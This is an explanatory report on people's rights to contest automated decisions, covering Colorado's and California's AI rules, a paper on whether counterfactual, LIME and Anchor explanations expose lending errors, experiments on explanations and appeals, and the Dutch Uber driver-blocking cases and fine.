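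Human review could help even an applicant who had not found the error. The introduced bill required the reviewer to be trained, to have authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. A reviewer who checked the original payment records could discover that the missed payment belonged to somebody else, while one who looked only at the lender's file would get 330 points again.

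The introduced bill also let a deployer withhold trade secrets if it told the person it was doing so, whereas under European law an authority or court decides whether they can be withheld.

Because lenders already send federal notices, the introduced bill allowed them to satisfy both laws with one letter if it also met Colorado's requirements. A lender might add a short statement that an automated system had materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information.

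### What the November rules require

The act left important details to Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who published draft rules in August 2026 and adopted a revised version on 19 November. The act requires a description of the system's role, but the August draft required more. According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the description had to cover the decision, the parts played by the AI and by human reviewers, and the specific principal reasons, which would give rejected job applicants something close to a credit notice.

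Staney (2026), who writes a newsletter for recruiters, describes the adopted rules in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. He says the account must explain the tool's role, but does not mention principal reasons. If a rejected candidate asks for more information, the employer must answer within 15 days. If she asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to complete the review, in which AI "may not assist".

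These duties apply only if the tool materially influenced the decision. The rules presume that it did if the system produced a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. In the August draft, the presumption also required the output to be consistent with the final outcome. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, an employer can cite a decision that went against the output, among other things, to rebut the presumption.

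In the rules' example, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score for each. The rules still presume that the score influenced her decision. She can probably rebut this presumption with evidence that she considered substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it this way.

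Putting the burden of proof on the employer makes sense because a rejected candidate cannot see how the manager used the score. But if the employer successfully rebuts the presumption, the act doesn't cover that decision, and the employer doesn't have to give the candidate an account or a review. The employer keeps the evidence of human judgment, and a candidate who doubted it would have to persuade the attorney general to act, since the act gives individuals no new right to sue.

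Enforcement will be limited at first. Until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. In a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, a court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI sued in April, when the 2024 law was still on the books. On 3 December the new rules were adopted but not yet final.

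### Objections to the rules

Business groups objected most strongly to the timetable. In September the lenders' association AFSA (2026) warned that companies might have only two months to prepare after the state finalized the rules. They would have to write a Colorado disclosure to accompany the federal notice, build it into their systems, and train qualified reviewers. The state ultimately adopted the rules only six weeks before the act's starting date, although the court order gives companies some relief.

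The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that the promise was not binding and left the key words undefined. He asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines, and a cost analysis.

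Crenshaw also wanted the presumption of influence narrowed to match the act. The act applies only if the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, and a manager can glance at a score that meets neither condition. The objection has some merit for small employers, which may now have to document ordinary hiring decisions to show that the act doesn't apply. Without the presumption, though, a deployer could avoid the act by claiming that its staff had ignored the score, and outsiders would have little way to disprove this.

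By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed her own comment, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. She argued that an invitation to appeal is not enough, and that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. She proposed reasons specific to each decision and records of what human reviewers had considered.

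The loan example supports Thornhill's point about reasons, because an applicant who knew only that the lender had used "payment history" would have a weak basis for an appeal. Records of the review would also matter, because they would show if the reviewer had merely recalculated 330 points from the false entry without going back to the source.

### California's rules

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, will also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover fewer decisions than Colorado's act but entitle people to more information about the ones they cover. The table follows Zweifel-Keegan's (2026) comparison in *A view from DC*, published by an association of privacy professionals.

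| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses that meet a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households |
| Which systems | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that make a decision without meaningful human involvement |
| Information before the decision | A notice that the deployer uses such a system | How the system works, which categories of data affect its output, and how to opt out |
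| Information afterwards | A description of the system's role in an adverse decision | On request, the system's parameters, its output about the person and how the business used it |
| Ways to change the result | Correction of data and human review | An alternative process without the system, or a human appeal, with exceptions |

The states differ mainly in how they treat human involvement. California exempts a system if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyzes that output along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The hiring manager who interviewed every candidate would probably meet this test, but in Colorado she would start with a presumption against her. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained to the Colorado attorney general that the state's threshold was much lower than California's. California also doesn't cover insurance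 or public benefits.

Someone covered by California's rules can learn more through the right of access than from a Colorado account. If the rules covered the lender in our example, the applicant could ask for her 330 points and the parameters behind them, which would be enough to show her that something in the file was wrong. Colorado's act helps her more directly with fixing the error, because it lets her correct false data used in the decision. She can't demand a correction of the score itself, since the act excludes scores, predictions and opinions.

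A business in California must offer either an opt-out from the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do a job or a course are exempt if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant may be unable to tell whether a tool meets those conditions, because that requires evidence of how it performs across many applicants. She cannot get that evidence by asking about her own result.

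### What outside reviewers lost in Colorado

An impact assessment could have given reviewers such evidence, for example by showing whether the lender's 40-point penalty fell mostly on one group. Colorado's new accounts each cover only one person, so a thousand refused applicants could each receive an accurate description of the same system's role without anyone having to compare their results.

The 2026 act does require some documents about the system as a whole. Developers must give deployers, the companies using the system, a description of its intended uses, the categories of training data and its known limitations, and tell them about material updates. The act does not require developers or deployers to publish these documents. Journalists and researchers may learn little from a public notice beyond the fact that a company uses an automated system.

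The attorney general can investigate, and the three years of records could help. The bill as introduced suggested that these records include version numbers, change logs and documents on steps to reduce problems. An investigator could use them to find out which version of the system produced a decision. To determine whether that version treated groups differently, the investigator would still need outcome data and would have to do the analysis that an impact assessment might have contained.

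The 2024 law never took effect, so reviewers lost only a future source of evidence. They can still look for discrimination through the courts. The new act leaves existing discrimination law in place and sets out how to divide fault between developers and deployers. However, removing the effects test from Regulation B gave lenders one fewer federal reason to measure whether a model disadvantages a protected group. New York City went further than Colorado on disclosure by requiring employers to publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools.

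## Whether explanations give people grounds to challenge a decision

A lender can explain a refusal truthfully and still give the applicant no grounds for getting it reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to prove this for three common kinds of explanation, even when the applicant has sound intuitions about how lending should work. They then identify other evidence that should make a lender change its decision. In experiments, explanations also seem to make people less inclined to appeal.

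### Four ways to be wrong

The paper judges a lender by the lender's own aims. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who they are. It therefore estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and lends if the estimate is above a threshold. The definitions need five quantities:

- y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not.
- x is her true data, and p(x) is the proportion of people with those data who would repay.
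- x′ is the data in the lender's file, and q(x′) is the model's estimate of her chance of repaying.

The lender approves her if q(x′) is greater than the threshold, t.

| Error | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the person | The decision differs from y | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Wrong given her data | The decision differs from the one that p(x) and t require | The lender refuses someone whose true data put her above the threshold |
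| Wrong decision nearby | For some data close to hers, q leads to a different decision from p | The lender would wrongly refuse or approve someone similar |
| Wrong estimate nearby | For some data close to hers, q differs from p | The model misjudges someone similar, perhaps without changing any decision |

Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 90 percent, and 80 out of 100 people with identical data would repay. Given their data, the lender is right to refuse all 100, even though 80 of them would have repaid. In the paper's extreme case, all the evidence suggests that an applicant will not repay, but she later wins the lottery and does. Nobody could have shown at the time that the lender was wrong about her.

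If the lender's file on an applicant is accurate and the decision is wrong given her data, then there is at least one wrong decision on data at or near hers, and at least one wrong estimate behind it. But a wrong estimate, or a wrong decision on similar data, doesn't show that the decision about her was wrong. Most models make errors somewhere, so an error near her data is weak evidence about her own case.

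These definitions don't cover every complaint. An applicant may think the lender should accept more risk, or that it shouldn't use her age even if age predicts repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but their results concern only whether the lender's facts and predictions are correct.

### Combining an explanation with an intuition

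Many scholars expect explanations to help people contest decisions. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the most detailed account is a 2018 article by Selbst and Barocas, who argued that people must combine an explanation with their own intuitions. For example, an applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. She would expect the opposite, so she would suspect a mistake.

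Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a case with a well-known German credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers. They trained a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. The model was poor. It was correct for 68 percent of test cases, and approving everybody would have worked slightly better because 70 percent of the borrowers were good risks. The researchers also picked this applicant because she was closer to approval than anyone else the model refused. The example illustrates a conflict with intuition but doesn't show how often one occurs.

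To find out what such a conflict proves, they assume the applicant's intuition is correct and look for cases where the decision about her is still right. Their examples use an invented lender with one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying equals x, and the threshold for approval is a 0.5 chance, so the lender should approve everyone with x above 0.5. But its model's estimate of that chance rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. "Nearby" means within 0.1.

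| x (true chance of repaying) | Model's estimate | Right decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

To produce a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision, a program searches for data as similar as possible to the applicant's that would have led the lender to the other decision. Intuitively, very similar people should get the same decision. If the applicant and her counterfactual should get the same decision but the lender treats them differently, the lender must be wrong about one of them.

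It may not be wrong about her. The lender refuses an applicant at 0.20 and would have approved her at 0.26. She is right that the two cases deserve the same decision, but that decision is a refusal, and the lender's mistake is to approve people at 0.26. (The paper uses 0.25, which its own model would refuse.)

The intuition also fails near any legitimate cutoff. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two applicants aged 17 and 18, where only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Similarly, the lender in the first section refuses people with 349 points and approves people with 350. When it tells the refused applicant that she needed €5,000 more income, she learns where the cutoff is but not whether the lender made a mistake.

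LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a form of feature attribution. It generates many artificial applicants whose data are close to the real applicant's, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Each feature's weight in that formula shows whether it raises or lowers the score for applicants like this one. For the lender in the first section, LIME would return the weights 4, −3 and −40, because the scoring formula is already linear.

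The intuition here is about direction, for example that more income should never hurt an applicant. It can be false, since very high incomes sometimes come from volatile self-employment. In the invented example, a higher x always means a better chance of repaying. LIME finds a weight of −2 around x = 0.60, so the model's estimate moves in the wrong direction there, but the model still correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point. Similarly, if a different model's estimate fell from 0.4 to 0 as x rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the direction would be wrong, but the model would still correctly refuse every applicant in that range.

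LIME only approximates the model, so a surprising weight might be LIME's error. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore require the formula's average squared error to be smaller than the variance, across the artificial applicants, of the feature's contribution, which is its weight times its value. Suppose LIME gives income a negative weight although the model is accurate nearby, so the model's estimates never fall as income rises. Among functions that never fall, the closest to a falling line is a flat one, and the average squared gap between them equals that variance. A smaller error is therefore possible only if the model is wrong somewhere nearby. The proof assumes that LIME varies each feature independently.

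An Anchor is a short list of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for people similar to the applicant. The lender in the first section refuses everyone with an income of at most €42,000, a debt ratio above 26 percent and at least one missed payment. An Anchor listing these three conditions would lead the applicant to the false entry in her file, but a copy of the file would too.

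The matching intuition is that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. In the invented example, one Anchor is that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, while a correct rule is to refuse everyone below 0.5. The two conflict between 0.25 and 0.5, where the model wrongly approves people. But the rule doesn't cover an applicant at 0.55, and the lender was right to approve her.

This counterexample is weaker than the other two. The paper's theorem about Anchors concerns someone to whom the rule does apply. If she should get the loan under a correct rule and the lender refuses her, the lender is wrong in her case. That doesn't make Anchors more useful, because the rule and the refusal prove the error without an Anchor. She would still have to convince the lender that her rule is correct, which is probably what they disagree about.

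### Evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, disagreement among equally good models, and overlooked facts.

The applicant in the first section has a simple case because the lender used wrong data. Without the false missed payment, she would have 370 points instead of 330, and the pass mark is 350. The formal argument assumes that the model is right, so if correcting her data reverses its decision, the refusal was wrong given her true data. A lender could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. But an error that doesn't change the result isn't enough. If the lender's only error had been to overstate her debt ratio by two percentage points, correcting it would bring her to 336 points and the refusal would stand.

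Developers make many choices when they train a model. Some reflect knowledge of the field, some follow convention, and others are arbitrary, such as the random number used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the missed payment really is the applicant's, and the lender trains ten equally good models, of which four approve her and six refuse her. Only one decision is right given her data. If she should be approved, six models are wrong, and if she should be refused, four are, so the estimated chance that a model drawn at random from this process is wrong about her is at least 0.4. In general, this lower bound is the proportion of models that approve or the proportion that refuse, whichever is smaller.

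This holds only if her data are correct, the lender's model is a random draw from the process, and nobody has good reason to think it is better than the others. Ten models are also a small sample, and the estimate tends to be too low.

The figure describes how reliably the process decides her case, regardless of which decision she got, so it does not mean that the refusal has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. If nine of the ten models approved her and the lender happened to use the tenth, she would have a much stronger complaint, but the bound would fall to 0.1. A lender should therefore report how many models approved her. With four out of ten, she can fairly ask for a review, but it is hard to see why the lender would have to reverse a decision that most of its models produced.

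The cause of the disagreement also matters. If all ten estimates lie close to the threshold, she is a borderline case. If they are far apart, the data provide little information about people like her, and more might settle the question.

Overlooked facts are relevant information that the model never used. In the paper's example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. A loan applicant might show that a relative has agreed to guarantee the loan. A decision that was right given the original data can turn out to be wrong once someone considers the new fact. The paper relies on the principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed this principle in 1947.

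Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal predictions lead to no more wrong decisions, on average, when they use additional evidence. As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 50 percent. Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 90 percent. It approves 100 people, of whom 95 would repay, and so makes 5 errors. A new fact then divides them into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom 45 would. The second group's chance is exactly 90 percent, so the lender refuses them and makes 45 errors. Weighting the errors to match the threshold repairs the theorem. For this lender, one bad loan would count as much as nine wrongful refusals, and the new fact would leave the weighted total of errors unchanged.

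In practice, no lender has a model that includes every fact an applicant might raise. The applicant has to explain why a missing fact makes her significantly more likely to repay, and she and the lender negotiate.

| Evidence | What the lender would have to provide | What the applicant would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The data it used about her, and a limited number of trial runs with other values | Prove the correct values |
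| Disagreement among models | The results for her from a random sample of equally good models, chosen without regard to her data | Argue that the disagreement justifies a review or reversal |
| Overlooked facts | A way to submit further evidence | Explain why it changes her chance of repaying |

Lenders could object that they would have to train and check several models, expose trade secrets, and pay staff to read submissions. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest could become meaningless without this information, and that a lender unable to provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of it. This last argument is strong for personal data, which people can obtain, and for new facts, since people have a right to express their view. It is weaker for disagreement among models, because the CJEU's ruling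 covers the procedure "actually applied", and the lender did not apply the other nine models to her.

### When an explanation justifies a review

Requiring proof that a decision is wrong may set too high a standard for someone who has just been refused. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review. They adopt the lower standard, under which information supports a challenge if it shows a serious possibility of error.

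Some counterfactuals meet this standard. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have got the job with one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that even if the extra year is the smaller change, Kenji can use the counterfactual about race to challenge the decision, because an employer may not base it on race. The example shows that counterfactuals can be more useful than the title *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* might suggest, though it doesn't contradict the theorems, which ignore discrimination.

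Other cases require more than a counterfactual. A discrimination lawsuit over personality tests centered on Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and had applied for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result. His side would still have to show that his illness had caused the bad result and that it was irrelevant to the work.

A single counterfactual is easy to produce, but ruling out discrimination may require many. A woman who isn't white might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but accepted if she were a white man. Testing therefore has to cover combinations of changes as well as single ones, which means three tests for two yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which results to disclose can leave out those that suggest discrimination.

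Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model a limited number of their own questions. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar for checking the effect of wrong data. The limit protects other people's privacy and makes it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers, but it also makes people more likely to miss the question that matters. Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who know the law, the field and the model, although they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

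They reach the same conclusion as Freiesleben and colleagues about errors in the file. Nothing ensures that a bank would choose the counterfactual that exposes the error, so it would do better to show the applicant her record and ask if it is correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that lender and applicant both want accurate decisions, so good evidence should settle the matter. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial and leave open who should then provide the evidence. Huang and Grote expect conflict, because an institution that admits errors may lose trust or face legal claims. Their view seems closer to what happened to CK in Austria, who had a final judgment but could not get the credit agency to comply with it.

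### Justification instead of technical explanation

Górski rejects technical explanations for consumers on different grounds, comparing a lender with a judge. People expect a judge to give reasons based on facts and law, not to describe the firing neurons or wandering thoughts that led to the judgment. A judge who relies on an expert witness also can't just report that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys a score should likewise give the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the result.

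He draws on research with lawyers, some of it his own. Researchers gave the lawyers passages in which a program had highlighted the parts most relevant to its classification, and the lawyers were unsure what to make of them. Since lawyers work with evidence and argument professionally, a loan applicant is unlikely to do better with a list of weights.

Górski's proposal could help the applicant in the first section. A lender that had to state the facts behind its refusal would have to mention the missed payment. She could then deny missing it, or question whether one missed payment justifies refusing her. LIME's weights would include neither the entry in her file nor the lender's reasons for the penalty.

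The comparison with a judge is less convincing when the score decides the case. A judge's written reasons matter because a higher court can overturn a judgment if they are inadequate. A lender's reasons would matter similarly only if the lender had to reconsider a refusal whenever its reasons were inadequate. If the lender could just cite the score again, the calculation would be the real reason for the refusal, and the applicant would need to know whether the calculation was correct.

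### Experiments on trust and appeals

In a study announced in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how people respond to explanations. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

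| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust by making the procedure seem fairer, and that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust.

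The process explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the outcome explanation did (0.93 points). A description of how an AI system works gives a litigant little information about whether the court decided her case correctly. The drop therefore probably had more to do with how the court seemed to treat people than with evidence that its ruling was correct. Even so, both averages stayed above the midpoint of the scale, and participants were only saying what they would do in an imagined case.

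In 2023 Yurrita and colleagues studied how explanations, human oversight and the possibility of contesting a decision affect perceptions of fairness. People may also judge a procedure as fairer when they win. The Dublin researchers avoided this complication by asking all participants to imagine an unfavorable ruling.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) partly addresses whether explanations help people recognize a wrong decision, though its participants made parole decisions instead of receiving them. Explanations about fairness significantly improved participants' ability to correctly deny parole to people who would reoffend, but had a negligible effect on overall accuracy. The researchers suggest that participants may have moved toward the values built into the explanations. That would be useful if the values were sound, but it would also mean that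 whoever designs an explanation can influence the people who read it.

Evaluations of AI in the justice system have added little evidence on this question so far. A review described in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found that they cover efficiency and task performance well but give too little attention to fairness, people's understanding and whether the procedure is legitimate.

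### Whether fewer appeals are a success

A court might welcome the Dublin results because appeals take time and money and many fail, but fewer appeals are good for litigants only if the people who give up had weak cases. The announcement does not state whether the imagined ruling was right. Suppose, for example, that a court rules against 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly.

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | All appeals | Wrong rulings nobody appeals |
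|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| An explanation that helps people recognize errors | 70 | 270 | 340 | 30 |
| An explanation that only reassures people | 34 | 306 | 340 | 66 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by the same amount, but 30 wrong rulings go unchallenged with one and 66 with the other. Researchers could distinguish them experimentally by giving some participants a ruling with an error and comparing who appeals.

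Metikoš and van Domselaar would look beyond errors in judging the result, because they also value contesting a decision as a matter of dignity. On this view, the finding about respect could support explanations, since people who feel that a court takes them seriously gain something even when they lose. But if a court offers a reassuring description in place of a hearing, litigants may feel respected without getting a chance to answer the case against them.

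A court that already uses explanations could check their effect by having independent judges re-examine a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed. The judges could estimate how many wrong rulings went unappealed, and the court could compare that estimate with the figure from before it introduced explanations.

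## Uber's automatic blocking of drivers

Drivers lose their Uber income as soon as the company blocks their account. The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber let software block drivers in Europe without anyone reviewing the case. In August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR. Other drivers had gone to court in Amsterdam to find out why Uber had closed their accounts. In April 2023 they won a ruling that entitled them to an explanation, but six months later Uber still hadn't provided it.

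### What the authority found

The case began with 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers when it detected possible fraud or when customers rated them too low. If the low ratings continued, the block became permanent. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

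The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 bans fully automated decisions with serious effects. CNIL, France's data protection authority, worked on the case with the Dutch, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Article 13 covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data, and Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The Dutch authority says that Uber has since stopped both violations.

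The drivers got no warning and no opportunity to appeal, according to *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, the Swiss association that helped them obtain their data. It is less clear what Uber should have told them because, as The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted in August, neither side had published the full decision.

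Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says that its policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension. It told Reuters that fraud blocks were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review. The authority says that software sometimes permanently closed drivers' accounts for low ratings, while Uber says that it has never automated a permanent closure. Uber would hold any records of which employee approved each closure and what that employee looked at, which could settle the question.

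Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, since only 126 people in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers the software blocked for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders can't compare the fine with the number of drivers harmed. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum would have been about €1.78 billion, according to a calculation in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

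### What drivers asked for in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers worked in Britain. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps workers obtain their data, supported them. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a commentary on the rulings by Metikoš (2023), the drivers wanted the companies to explain how they matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

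One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber disclosed in general terms in its privacy notice that it used automated decision-making, including to deactivate users for fraud. But it didn't tell three of the four what they had allegedly done in the message it sent them, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber told all four that its decision was final.

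The court held that Uber owed these three drivers information on the factors behind the decision and their weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case, it added that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The second requirement probably matters more to a driver accused of fraud. He might learn from the weights that detours count more than canceled trips, but he would still not know which of his trips looked suspicious.

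Uber objected that the information would expose trade secrets, helping drivers to evade its fraud checks and competitors to copy them. Dutch law allows a company to refuse access where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court decided that withholding everything was neither, because Uber could protect its secrets by disclosing only part of the information. Two years later, the CJEU also rejected blanket secrecy in CK's case.

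Uber's point about evasion has some merit. A driver who knew exactly how long a detour had to be to trigger a block could keep his detours slightly shorter. But Uber could keep that limit secret and still tell drivers which trip had led to the accusation.

### Human review on paper

The court read Article 15 as giving drivers a right to this information only if software alone had made the decision. Uber said its software, which applied dozens of rules, only raised the suspicion. Two employees from a risk team then decided, and internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's findings. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the lower court's ruling in the same dispute, the two had to agree.

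The appeal court wanted evidence that the employees had followed this procedure and found none for the three drivers who had received no details. Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced those decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

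Uber had to supply this evidence, which mattered because a driver who has only a message on his phone can't prove what happened in an office in Kraków. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that, after the 2021 ruling, the union and Worker Info Exchange complained that drivers had to prove a decision was automated before they could demand transparency. Colorado's new rules address the same difficulty by presuming that a score influenced the decision.

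The fourth driver lost. Uber had told this driver which behavior led to the closure and said it had held a personal interview beforehand, which the driver did not dispute. The court accepted that a human had taken part, so Article 22 did not apply. The claim for information therefore failed too, and this driver, who had received the most information from Uber, had no right to learn how the software had worked.

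Even if a driver was interviewed, the interviewer may have had no power to overrule the software. Metikoš cites European guidelines that require the person involved to have the power and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority took a similar position in draft guidance in March 2025, adding that reviewers must use this power when a case warrants it. Metikoš would also extend the right to an explanation to decisions in which a human has the final say but an algorithm plays a crucial part. Austria's data protection authority granted a request for an explanation of such a decision in 2020.

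A court or regulator could test a company's claim by asking how often its reviewers disagree with the software. If the reviewers looked at 1,000 suspected drivers and confirmed every suspicion, either the software made no mistakes or the reviewers missed the ones it made. An independent person could then re-examine a sample of the files to find out which.

Some lawmakers are moving away from requiring a human to take part in making decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that British law has permitted most significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards. The European Commission's pending amendment to Article 22 would clarify that a company may leave a decision to software even when a person could have made it. Drivers would then depend more on their right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

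### What Uber handed over

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The fullest account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, comes from the drivers' side. Uber had sent more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated decision. It again argued that the account closures were not automated and that it had to protect its trade secrets.

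Uber owed the drivers a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay, which by then had reached €584,000 for 146 days. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, gives the same amounts. The judge refused to cap the penalty and thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

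Unlike CK's credit agency, Uber sent an explanation after it lost its case, but the explanation described the risk team rather than the software that had raised the suspicion. Even if the description was accurate, the drivers could not use it to dispute that suspicion.

### Groups that pooled data and complaints

A single blocked driver can't easily tell whether the block was a mistake or part of a general practice. Groups such as Worker Info Exchange and PersonalData.IO help many drivers request their own data and then compare the results. These groups became outside reviewers of Uber without being appointed, by using a right that each driver already had.

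Uber tried to stop this in the 2021 cases by arguing that drivers who sought their data collectively were abusing data protection law, but the court disagreed. According to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, the court also confirmed that unions and other third parties could set up a "data trust", a pool of workers' data. Under Worker Info Exchange's plan, drivers would receive their data directly and then decide whether to contribute it to the trust.

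The French drivers also pooled their complaints. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization, filed a collective complaint with the CNIL in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The case passed to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Before the 2026 fine, the complaint led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, both of which Uber is contesting. The 2023 fine was partly about access to data, since the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) found that the form for requesting data was too hard to find in the drivers' app. The 2024 fine was for transferring drivers' data to the United States.

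Pooled data can also reveal effects that no individual would notice. In 2026 a foundation connected with this work brought a collective claim over how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. It asked the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the damage from trip data it had obtained through access requests. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, 48 percent of the drivers in the Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7 percent lost an average of £5,337.

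These estimates are preliminary, and one side in a lawsuit commissioned them. Drivers whose pay has fallen may also be more likely to request their data, which would make the losses look more common than they are. But one driver's records could hardly have supported any estimate, because a single driver can't tell the effect of a software change from a bad year.

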